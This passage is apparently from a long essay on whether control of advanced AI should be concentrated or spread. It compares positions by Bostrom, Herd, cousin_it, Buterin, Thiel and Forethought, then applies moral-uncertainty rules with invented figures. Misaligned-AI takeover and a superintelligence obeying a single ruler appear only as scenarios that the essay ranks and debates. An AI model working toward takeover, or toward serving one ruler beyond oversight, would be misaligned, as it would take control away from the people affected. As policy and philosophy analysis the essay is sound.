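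Forecasts differed widely. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the participant finm put the chance of extinction this century, as defined, at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing the point where extinction becomes unavoidable at roughly 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought there was about a 90% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out life on Earth this century unless governments enforced a global moratorium. He did not expect the AI to count as life or to matter morally. He also thought many people who disagreed with the statement would change their minds if they believed, as he did, that extinction was more than 50% likely within five years.

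MacAskill favoured work on better futures partly because he expected the public to pay for preventing extinction. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller trade-offs could be applied to one this large. The figure also covers only the deaths of people now alive, so it doesn't measure how much Americans care whether humanity continues.

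Others thought the debate had little practical use. *jackva's quick takes* objected that few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims. Promoting democracy, for example, might help with both.

A commenter on *Announcing* gave the kind of ranking that the vote could not. From best to worst, it runs:

1. An enlightened human society that shares the commenter's moral views, with power fairly widely spread
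2. Human control, about as democratic as today
3. A human dictator
4. Human extinction in which other primates survive and may evolve a new civilization
5. The end of all life on Earth, with aliens who might settle space instead
6. Takeover by a misaligned AI
7. The end of all life on Earth, with no aliens
8. Various s-risks

This commenter would rather have a human dictator than a misaligned AI in charge, the opposite of Davidson's tentative view. They rank the AI below the end of life on Earth because they expect aliens to share more of our values than the AI would. Someone with the same values who was sure there were no aliens would rank the AI higher.

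## How strategists who favour concentration or diffusion rank the outcomes

Few people rank the outcomes as openly as the EA Forum commenter who listed eight futures in order. Most people who argue for concentrating or spreading AI power don't say exactly how bad or how likely they think each outcome is. Their arguments still depend on both judgments, and readers can usually work out which one matters more to the argument.

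### Policing a vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were only grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments there could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the materials, and many cities would have been destroyed.

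Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people today.

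Protection against most black balls would require intensive policing within states and a global authority strong enough to control the states themselves. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world income. Governments might have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

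Bostrom does not conclude that governments should do this. The strength of the reason for doing it is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves that probability open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Like Caplan, he warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he thinks some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

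How much extra risk of dystopia is worth accepting to prevent devastation depends on what counts as devastation. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world income of more than half for over a decade. Today, 15% would be 1.2 billion people. Civilization would probably recover, so on a scale where a permanent dystopia is worth 0 and a future without the disaster is worth 1, someone who counts mainly the long future might value this outcome at 0.95. Suppose Bostrom's hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and policing would prevent the disaster entirely. Policing is then worthwhile only if it raises the risk of dystopia by less than 2.5 percentage points. If the disaster were extinction, also worth 0, the limit would be 50 points.

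Some critics argue that surveillance isn't the only remedy, because vaccines, protective equipment and drugs could also protect people from an engineered disease. They add that a state able to watch everyone might not use that power to stop pandemics. Defenders of the argument reply that a black ball is by definition a technology that ordinary protection fails to stop. They also point out that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere. The two sides differ mostly in their forecasts of whether such technologies exist and whether governments would act well.

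### A monopoly on dangerous weapons

A 2025 argument by a researcher who works on limiting the spread of dangerous AI goes further. It assumes that advanced AI will let people design cheap weapons that are offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with them is much cheaper than defending against them. For example, an attacker could release two pandemics at once, or hide a nuclear bomb in a shipping container to bypass missile defences. Drugs and outbreak monitoring might be little use against "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things.

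The cost of training a given AI system also falls quickly, so the longer governments wait, the more people they will have to monitor. Once a powerful model is public, nobody can take it back. The researcher expects the United States and China to take over their leading AI companies and then use their advantage to keep everyone else from building such systems.

The researcher thinks this would probably be acceptable, because AI would make a high standard of living so cheap that even rulers with only a little goodwill could give everyone an excellent life. The researcher also considers s-risks very unlikely. The main loss would be that moral progress might stop.

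If wide access offered even a modest chance of settling space, a total utilitarian might reject this trade, as they would reject the guaranteed billion-year plateau. But if wide access were certain to end in extinction, they too should choose the monopoly.

### Herd and cousin_it on a single ruler

Seth Herd argued that a race between many owners of AI would reward whoever struck first, and he defended concentration in a 2026 debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. The two revised their statements in response to each other for about ten rounds before publishing them.

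Like Habryka, Herd thinks secure power would make most rulers kinder, because most people have more goodwill than ill will. Herd adds that past rulers also did harm because they needed other people's labour or land, or acted on bad advice. In the Soviet Union, for instance, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and met the target by slaughtering so many animals that output later collapsed. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need anyone's labour and could get honest advice.

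Herd estimates a 90–99% chance that one person with lasting control of such an AI would produce a good or very good future. The remaining 1–10% is the chance that the ruler would be truly horrible, which could mean vast suffering. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. Wide access seems worse to Herd because preventing a race to strike first would probably require surveillance so thorough that it would concentrate power anyway.

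In reply, cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. King Leopold II of Belgium, for example, was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. Herd can answer that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with AI would not need from anyone. But the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either, and that did not protect them. A ruler who wanted happy subjects could also create new ones and neglect the existing population. cousin_it does not expect rulers to want honest advice either, since the US government had recently demanded that models from the AI company Anthropic not restrict it.

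cousin_it argues that if access were wide, defenders would have better technology too. Other people's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's. Large weapons would be easier for powerful states to detect. Spreading power has also worked well before. India had famines that killed millions under British rule and none on that scale after independence. cousin_it admits that someone in a basement might still invent a machine that could destroy the world, but considers the danger from overlords much more certain.

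Readers of the debate also objected to Herd's view of moral growth. They argued that people often improve because life forces them to, and that a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never feel that pressure. One reader compared such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for. Herd replied that the ruler would not have to grow, because anyone who even slightly preferred other people's happiness to their suffering could tell the AI to make everyone's lives better.

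Herd expects AI to create so much wealth that even 1% of it would make everyone else richer than anyone has ever been. cousin_it instead expects powerful rivals to spend any surplus competing with one another, and those who care least about ordinary people to win. Herd's estimate for a single secure ruler would not apply if several overlords shared power.

### Arguments for spreading power

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) defines it as decentralized and democratic progress that speeds up defensive technologies more than those for causing harm. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he considers technological progress a great benefit and wants it to continue. But he worries that people could become the passive "pets" of AI systems that make better decisions, and he criticizes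 plans that would give a small group extreme and opaque power.

Buterin fears both doom and irreversible human disempowerment. If defensive acceleration worked, it would reduce both dangers, so he would not have to decide which was worse. He would have to decide if it failed against even one weapon that could kill everyone. One critic objects that attackers already have a huge advantage in war if nuclear weapons are included.

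A post on the EA Forum argues against strict worldwide controls on computing power, which some people propose to slow AI down. Its author played a leading part in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips. The author argues that whoever ran such controls could use their great power to create a permanent authoritarian society, especially while democracy is weakening in many countries. The author thinks such a future could plausibly be worse than no future at all, and that controls would probably create more risk than they removed.

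Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure it goes to power stations without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips, which supporters of controls often compare to uranium, have many legitimate uses. The author spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there was probably none. The author still supports some export controls and rules that require chip sellers to know their customers.

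Giving the dystopia a value below zero makes controls harder to justify. If it is worth 0, controls are worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction by more than they raise the risk of dystopia. If it is worth −1, the reduction must be more than twice the increase. Controls that cut the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points and raised the risk of dystopia by 5 would be worthwhile in both cases.

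In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2024), the technology investor Peter Thiel describes the choice in biblical terms. Armageddon stands for destruction by nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI, and the Antichrist for a one-world state or its ruler. Thiel discusses two early twentieth-century stories in which the Antichrist takes over the world, neither of which really explains how. He thinks weapons invented since then supply the explanation, because a would-be ruler could talk constantly about Armageddon and frightened people would give up their freedom for "peace and safety".

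Thiel thinks absolute power would corrupt a world government, and people could not escape it by moving abroad. He says people should fear both a one-world state and Armageddon, but be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it." That neglect is a reason to pay more attention to tyranny, but it does not make tyranny worse than extinction. Thiel also notes that in the biblical account the one-world state comes first and Armageddon follows. If that forecast is right, a world government would not prevent Armageddon.

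Thiel has continued to make this case. d'Ancona quotes a 2025 interview in which Thiel called a totalitarian world state "another type of a bad singularity", and Fortune (2026) reported that he had recently spoken privately on the subject in Paris. In a later analysis, Fortune (2026) described how he casts AI safety researchers as legionnaires of the Antichrist, which turns a policy disagreement into a struggle between good and evil. Someone who took this literally might treat a world state as infinitely bad, so that no reduction in extinction risk could justify any step towards one. Thiel's own advice is less extreme. He wants technology to keep advancing and countries to keep trading, with sceptics of globalization negotiating the treaties.

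*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists seven dangers of putting one organization in control of AI and four of spreading control, and suggests that spreading it might be the lesser evil. It assigns no probabilities, and the number of dangers does not show how bad or likely they are. One danger it lists is that rival powers might attack a project that seemed about to take over the world. The worked example left this out, giving concentration no risk of disorderly conflict. If including it moved 10 percentage points of probability from a good future to disorder under concentration, the break-even weight for dystopia would rise from 0.4 to about 0.53.

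### Ways to avoid the choice

Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence for now, or that developers gave it good values of its own instead of making it simply obey its owner. Herd calls support for concentration a compromise, because a pause looks unlikely. A pause would also need enforcement, and one way to enforce it is through the controls that the EA Forum argument warns about. AI with broadly shared values would not obey a tyrant, but somebody would still have to decide what those values were.

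MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider who that might be in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The organization that builds the first AGI would, by default, control what it and its successors do. If AI then improved fast enough, that organization could become a world government without anyone having planned it. MacAskill and Hadshar think this possibility makes several safeguards more desirable:

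- A coalition of democratic governments runs the project, so that if one of them turns authoritarian, the others can resist.
- The governing arrangement expires after a set number of years, when the members must negotiate a new one with the help of advanced AI.
- Each country has a fixed share of the votes, so none can gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, whether biological or digital.
- Countries outside the coalition receive major benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty.

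MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the step from autocracy to a coalition of democracies matters much more than the step from there to global democracy. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, but going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is only about a tenfold increase. This assumes that the ratio is what matters, and people left out of the coalition could reasonably object. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

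MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly and do not claim that such a coalition would be best overall. Fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed, and members might refuse to give up power when the arrangement expired. Outsiders might attack the project or cut corners on safety to catch up with it.

### The positions compared

| Position | How its supporters rank the outcomes | How likely they think the outcomes are | What could reverse the conclusion |
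|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: capacity for global policing (no final verdict) | Mass death may justify some extra risk of tyranny | No figure, but confidence that the world is safe is unreasonable | Evidence that black balls are very unlikely, or that policing would become oppressive |
| US–Chinese monopoly | Comfortable rule by a few is much better than mass death | Vast suffering is very unlikely | Affordable defences against every new weapon, or cruel rulers |
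| Herd: one secure ruler | Most rulers would bring a good future, but a sadist would be horrible | 90–99% good, 1–10% very bad | A credible plan for keeping the peace among many AI owners |
| cousin_it: wide access | Rule by overlords would be terrible for their subjects | Harm from overlords is much more certain than disaster from small groups | A cheap weapon that defenders could not anticipate |
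| Buterin: defensive acceleration | Doom and permanent disempowerment are both grave dangers | Superintelligence could cause either if people build it badly | Attack keeps a lasting advantage |
| Opposition to strict chip controls | Permanent tyranny is plausibly worse than extinction | Controls probably add more risk than they remove | A way to detect dangerous uses without watching everyone, or a much higher risk of extinction |
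| Thiel: no world state | Both dangers are terrible, but people neglect tyranny | No figures | People come to fear a world state as much as they fear Armageddon |
| Forethought: coalition of democracies | Autocracy is much worse than a coalition, which is only a little worse than global democracy | An intelligence explosion is fairly likely | Slow AI progress, or a high risk that rivals attack |
| Pause, or AI with good values | Herd and cousin_it both prefer these to obedient superintelligence | Herd thinks a pause is unlikely | Enforcement that itself leads to tyranny |

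Only Herd gives a numerical probability, and nobody gives a numerical weight. Any calculation therefore needs extra numbers.

### Do weights or forecasts separate them?

The next table puts Herd's and cousin_it's judgments into the break-even model. The two unmarked figures fall within Herd's ranges. The figures marked † are invented to fit the debaters' arguments.

| Outcome | Herd: concentration | Herd: diffusion | cousin_it: concentration | cousin_it: diffusion |
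|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 95% | 40%† | 20%† | 70%† |
| Permanent dystopia | 5% | 20%† | 80%† | 10%† |
| Human extinction | 0%† | 20%† | 0%† | 5%† |
| Disorderly conflict | 0%† | 20%† | 0%† | 15%† |

Suppose again that disorder is worth 0.8†. On cousin_it's forecasts, diffusion is better unless dystopia is worth more than about 0.89, which is almost as good as a flourishing future. Herd forecasts that diffusion makes dystopia more likely, because the most vicious owner may win the race to strike first. On those forecasts, concentration is better as long as dystopia is worth less than 2.6, which it always is. Herd and cousin_it could swap views on how bad tyranny is and neither would change sides, so their disagreement comes from their forecasts.

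With these figures, the forecast about rulers matters more than the one about wide access. Someone who agreed with Herd about rulers and with cousin_it about wide access would still choose concentration. Someone who agreed with cousin_it about rulers and with Herd about wide access would choose diffusion unless dystopia was worth more than 0.6. Herd's defence of concentration therefore depends heavily on the claim that secure power improves people. There is little direct evidence for this, because nobody has ever had power that secure.

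Bostrom and Thiel also seem to agree more about values than their conclusions suggest. Both regard mass destruction and a permanent world tyranny as terrible, and Bostrom describes the danger of a captured world government in much the same terms as Thiel. They differ mainly over whether anyone could keep a world authority within limits. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of surveillance data, whereas Thiel expects that nobody could check a power with no rivals.

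The values placed on the outcomes matter more in the disagreement between the defender of a US–Chinese monopoly and the opponent of strict chip controls. Suppose both agreed that a monopoly would cut the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points, raise the risk of permanent dystopia by 15 and raise the chance of a good future by 5.† Let extinction be worth 0 and a good future 1. If dystopia is worth 0.7†, the monopoly adds about 0.16 to the expected value of the future. If dystopia is worth −1†, the monopoly subtracts 0.10. If they valued dystopia this differently, they would choose differently even if they agreed on every factual question.

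Someone could also accept all of Herd's forecasts and still reject the conclusion because they weigh the outcomes differently. The weak negative utilitarian in the earlier example, who counted suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness, rated astronomical suffering at −20. If a horrible ruler would cause suffering on that scale and any other ruler would bring a future worth 1†, the expected value of a single ruler is 0.79 when the chance of a horrible one is 1%, and −1.1, which is worse than extinction, when it is 10%. This person would therefore need a much more precise estimate of that chance than Herd's before handing anyone that much power.

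## Choosing when unsure which moral view is right

The calculations so far have taken a person's value weights as given, but many people are unsure of theirs. Someone may find the total view most convincing and still suspect that tyranny is worse than extinction, or that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. Some philosophers think such a person should do what the true moral theory requires, even if they cannot know which theory that is. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, find this answer unhelpful. Since the end of the twentieth century, philosophers have proposed several rules that people could follow while still uncertain.

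### Three views of one choice

Suppose a person must choose between the two arrangements in the original worked example, with the same forecasts. They have 80% credence (degree of confidence) in a total view, 10% in a view that puts liberty first and 10% in a suffering-focused view. The weights are invented. Dystopia scores 0.5 on the total view, assuming that most lives in it are fairly good. On the suffering-focused view, happiness adds no value, so a good future without suffering is worth the same as an empty one.

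| | Total view | Liberty-first view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight of a good future | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight of permanent dystopia | 0.5 | −1 | −5 |
| Weight of human extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of disorderly conflict | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| **Value of concentration** | 0.85 | 0.55 | −1.00 |
| **Value of diffusion** | 0.835 | 0.76 | −0.27 |
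| **Better option** | Concentration, by 0.015 | Diffusion, by 0.21 | Diffusion, by 0.73 |

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to act on the theory you find most likely. It doesn't require comparing one theory's values with another's. Here the person finds the total view most likely, so they choose concentration.

However, the answer depends on how finely people divide theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions of it. Egoism is then the likeliest single theory, so following the rule means doing something this person is 90% sure is wrong. The same could happen to the person choosing between concentration and diffusion. If they split their 80% credence in the total view equally among ten versions that differed only in small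 details, each would have 8%, while the liberty-first and suffering-focused views would have 10% each. The rule would then favor diffusion, although the person had not changed their mind about anything that matters to the choice.

A variant avoids this by picking the option most likely to be right. Concentration has an 80% chance of being right however finely the person divides the total view. But this variant doesn't account for how much is at stake. The wrong option is worse than the right one by 0.015 on the total view and by 0.73 on the suffering-focused view.

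### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Someone who locks a bicycle probably thinks a thief is unlikely to take it on any given day. They lock it anyway, because turning a key costs much less than losing the bicycle. The most popular rule for moral uncertainty treats theories the same way. Each theory gives every option a degree of choiceworthiness, meaning how strong the reasons for choosing it are. A person multiplies each theory's figure by their credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If $c_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $V_i(a)$ is the value it gives to option $a$, the expected choiceworthiness of $a$ is

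$$EC(a) = \sum_i c_i\,V_i(a).$$

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give this rule a book-length defence.

In the example, concentration scores 0.68 + 0.055 − 0.10 = 0.635, and diffusion scores 0.668 + 0.076 − 0.027 = 0.717, which is 0.082 higher. This is despite the person being 80% confident in the total view, which favours concentration. The total view adds 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.012 to the case for concentration, while the suffering-focused view adds 0.073 to the case for diffusion. The suffering-focused view therefore has about six times the influence of the total view, despite having one-eighth of the credence. If the person still split the remaining credence equally between the other two views, they would need to be about 97% sure of the total view for the rule to favour concentration.

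The weak point is the assumption that all three theories use the same units. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with two populations, one of four people with an average wellbeing of 50 and one of 16 people with an average of 25. The average view, which ranks populations by average wellbeing, puts the smaller one ahead by 25. The total view puts the larger one ahead by 200. With equal credence in both views, the larger population seems better. But nothing in the average view fixes the size of its unit. Multiplying its values by a million would change neither its ranking of populations nor the proportions between its values, yet the smaller population would then come out ahead. In the AI example, multiplying the total view's values by eight would be enough to put concentration ahead.

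Defenders of the rule have suggested several ways to set the units. If two theories agree about some cases, those cases can supply a common unit. For example, the total view and a person-affecting view might agree on how good it is to cure someone who is already alive. Some other philosophers think all theories share a universal scale, and others think each person may set the exchange rate between theories for themselves, much as they set their own credences.

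In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant doubt that radically different theories can be compared on a universal scale. A strict duty-based theory sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, while one kind of utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse. A gambler can measure every result in money, but these two theories have no obvious common unit.

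### Giving each theory an equal say

If the theories have no natural common unit, we can impose one. Range normalization rescales each theory's values so that the gap between its best and worst case is 1. Variance normalization rescales them so that their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread, is 1. Both are meant to stop a theory from gaining influence just because its numbers are large.

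The result depends on which cases count towards the range. If the range covers only the two available options, the total view's lead of 0.015 and the other views' leads of 0.21 and 0.73 all become 1. Concentration then wins by 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Scaling this way is equivalent to choosing the option most likely to be right, so it also ignores the stakes. If the range covers the four possible outcomes, the three leads become 0.015, 0.105 and 0.146, and diffusion wins narrowly.

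| How the theories are scaled | Result |
|---|---|
| No scaling | Diffusion, by 0.082 |
| Range across the two options set to 1 | Concentration, by 0.6 |
| Range across the four outcomes set to 1 | Diffusion, by 0.013 |
| Standard deviation across the four outcomes set to 1 | Diffusion, by 0.029 |
| Range across the two options and a third, terrible one set to 1 | Diffusion, by 0.029 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the direction of each result is comparable.

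The last row adds an arrangement with an even chance of dystopia or extinction. All three views rank it below both concentration and diffusion, but adding it widens the total view's range by a much larger proportion than the others', which reverses the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss the same problem and suggest ignoring any option that another option beats on every theory. That restores the verdict for concentration, but it does not settle whether the scale should cover options or outcomes. A broader scale is less sensitive to which options are available, but it is hard to say which possibilities it should include.

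### Fanaticism

If the theories aren't rescaled, one with extreme stakes can control the choice even when the person gives it very little credence. Suppose the person splits their credence between the total view and the suffering-focused view. Just over 2% credence in the suffering-focused view is then enough to favor diffusion. If that view rated dystopia at −500 instead of −5, about 0.02% would be enough. Range normalization across the four outcomes would prevent this, since diffusion's lead under the suffering-focused view would be about 0.15 in both cases.

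Philosophers call a rule fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of something enormously valuable above a guaranteed modest good. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who can save a child from malaria or fund missionaries who promise to save a soul from hell. The donor thinks the religion is almost certainly false but accepts that, if it is true, a soul matters astronomically more than a life. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness may then require the donor to fund the missionaries. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which the stakes are large only because of numbers. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time, so someone who is almost certain that insects feel nothing might still have to devote nearly all their time and money to them.

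One response is to give extreme theories extremely low credence. MacAskill and Assadi point out a difficulty with this in their Forethought paper criticizing Maxipok. Suppose one theory implies that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses, and another implies that it is 100,000 times better. We know so little about such things that it seems unreasonable to consider the second theory a hundred times less likely. The same applies to theories with still higher stakes, without limit. The expected value of the best future could then be infinite, and we could not compare options.

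Another response is to reject the rule, but the philosopher Nick Beckstead showed that any way of handling uncertainty that avoids fanaticism must have one of two other faults. It may be too timid, refusing a tiny increase in risk even for an arbitrarily large increase in the prize, or it may be intransitive, preferring A to B and B to C but C to A.

### Why the total view can win in large populations

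Greaves and Ord show that something similar happens with theories that people take seriously. In one of their cases, everyone alive can give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the chance of extinction soon by one in 100,000. They assume that if humanity avoids imminent extinction, it will last a million years, with seven billion people in each century.

A million years at that rate means 70 trillion people. On the total view, lowering the risk therefore saves the equivalent of 700 million lives on average. The sacrifice gives up the equivalent of seven million lives, so the net gain is 99 times the loss. On a person-affecting view, the future people do not count, so only the loss remains. If the two views agree about the value of a present person's wellbeing, the sacrifice is worth making for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the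 person-affecting view.

The threshold falls to about one in 100 million for settling space. Greaves and Ord suppose that people alive now accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century in return for 100,000 settlements, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life.

The total view determines the choice because only its stakes grow with the number of people. The average view gives almost no weight to one more person in a population of billions, and a person-affecting view counts no one beyond the people who already exist. If the possible future is large enough, any credence above zero in the total view makes it decisive.

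The choice is more complicated for someone who also has credence in critical-level views, on which a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. These views combine with the total view into a single view whose threshold is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a threshold of 10 has the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a threshold of 2. If future lives fell below the combined threshold, creating them would be bad on this view, and creating more of them would be worse.

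The result does not ensure that the total view prevails in the AI example. Suppose the liberty-first view counts only people alive now, while the other two count everyone. If the future is ten times larger, the total view's contribution rises from 0.012 to 0.12, but the suffering-focused view's rises from 0.073 to 0.73, so diffusion wins by a larger margin. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that a theory could keep the total view from dominating if its opposition also grew without limit, but they doubt that any serious theory meets this condition. A suffering-focused view seems to meet it, provided the expected future contains enough suffering.

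People can also read the result as a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness. The most troubling consequence of expected choiceworthiness concerns the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than billions of people with excellent lives. Someone with very little credence in the total view would still have to act on something close to this conclusion if the enormous population were large enough. Greaves and Ord think rejection is a reasonable reaction, but they distinguish this case from reducing extinction risk. They think no honest inquirer should have less than about 1% credence in the total view, and that guarding against extinction on that basis is more like insuring a house than handing your wallet to a stranger who promises any reward you name.

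That comparison depends on the shared unit. Greaves and Ord warn that the total view might not win in practice if people normalized the theories instead.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) sketched an alternative that he and Ord were developing, an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. A theory doesn't get more delegates for implying that more is at stake, so a theory in which you have only a tiny credence has only a tiny amount of power.

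Newberry and Ord prefer a version in which the delegates negotiate as though a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. If delegates knew this, a group with 80 of the 100 seats could ignore everyone else. Because they expect a lottery, even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority a better deal.

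If concentration and diffusion are the only options, neither side has anything to offer the other, and concentration wins by 80 votes to 20. A third option, invented for this example, is for a coalition of states to control the most powerful AI under a charter that expires after a fixed term.

| | Concentration | Coalition with expiring charter | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 75% | 72% | 65% |
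| Permanent dystopia | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| Human extinction | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Disorderly conflict | 0% | 11% | 20% |
| Value on the total view | 0.85 | 0.848 | 0.835 |
| Value on the liberty-first view | 0.55 | 0.728 | 0.76 |
| Value on the suffering-focused view | −1.00 | −0.411 | −0.27 |

The total view's delegates expect a lottery with an 80% chance of concentration and a 20% chance of diffusion. They value the coalition slightly more than this lottery (0.848 against 0.847), and the other delegates value it much more, so all the delegates gain by voting for it. Without scaling, expected choiceworthiness still favours diffusion by about 0.007. Newberry and Ord argue that expected choiceworthiness is generally poor at recommending compromises, because it often favours an extreme option as soon as one theory's gain outweighs another's loss.

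The parliament can give inconsistent answers, however. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so a person who faced these choices one at a time could end up back at the option they started with. Putting every decision of a lifetime before the parliament at once would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord also concede that real parliaments have no agreed best design, so the analogy leaves much unspecified.

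### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and use a standard model of negotiation, the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from a disagreement point, $d$, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. The solution is the option $a$ that maximizes

$$\prod_i \big(V_i(a) - V_i(d)\big)^{c_i}.$$

The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the highest product of the theories' gains over the disagreement point, with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that theory. Changing a theory's units multiplies every option's product by the same constant and leaves the winner unchanged, so nobody has to compare values between theories.

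Suppose failure to agree would leave each theory with its worst available result. If the only options are concentration and diffusion, the solution is a lottery. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of concentration. The total view's gain is proportional to $\lambda$ and the other two views' gains to $1-\lambda$, so the product is proportional to $\lambda^{0.8}(1-\lambda)^{0.2}$, which is highest when $\lambda$ is 0.8. If the coalition is also available, it is the solution instead. With each theory's possible gain scaled to 1, the coalition's product is about 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the lottery.

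An 80–20 lottery over the future of civilization is an odd compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with a donor torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity. The Nash solution treats splitting the money and tossing a weighted coin to decide which charity gets all of it as equally good, but people who want to split their donations rarely see it that way. A lottery gives each theory a fair chance, but the outcome may still be terrible according to some of them.

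Bargaining also gives different answers depending on whether decisions are made one at a time or together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, a woman is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing extinction. Under the bargaining model, if she takes each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should refuse to kill and give the money to preventing extinction, because the money matters more under utilitarianism and not killing matters more under common-sense morality. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that some form of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining, though they think the problem of fanaticism might reverse that judgment.

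### Moral trade

Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the Nash formula but change the disagreement point. They assign each theory a share of the person's resources, to be spent as that theory recommends unless bargaining produces something better. A donor who is 60% confident in one charity's cause and 40% in another's would therefore split the money 60–40 by default.

The default of splitting money between moral theories is sometimes wasteful. In one example, a donor is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to bring people into existence and so favours funding contraception. If the donor gives half the money to each, the two gifts cancel out. Malaria nets, however, have some value on both theories. If fertility treatment scores 10 and contraception −10 on total utilitarianism, the scores are reversed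 on anti-natalism, and nets score 3 on both, then splitting the money scores 0 on each theory and buying nets scores 3, so the donor should buy nets.

Ord calls this kind of deal moral trade when people with different moral views make it. The idea applies to AI policy, where a foundation that spent 80% of its budget campaigning for a single authority and 20% campaigning for open access would partly undo its own work. The foundation would probably do better to fund something valuable under both arrangements, such as ways to verify what an AI system will do.

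Gloor's list of projects that both upside-focused and downside-focused people can support is just as useful to one person who is unsure which view is right. Alternatively, Gloor suggests in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, that person could study population ethics until they are less unsure.

### Keeping options open

Acting well under uncertainty can mean choosing an option you know is not the best. Suppose 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts as water rises, and you cannot tell which. Blocking the shaft they are in would save them all, and blocking the other would kill them all. If you do nothing, both shafts partly flood and ten miners die. Doing nothing is the right choice, even though you know that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone. Similarly, the coalition in the AI example is not the best option on any of the three moral views, but on each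 view's own scale it is close to the best.

As well as dividing control of the institutions that govern advanced AI, MacAskill and Assadi suggest several ways to avoid irreversible mistakes:

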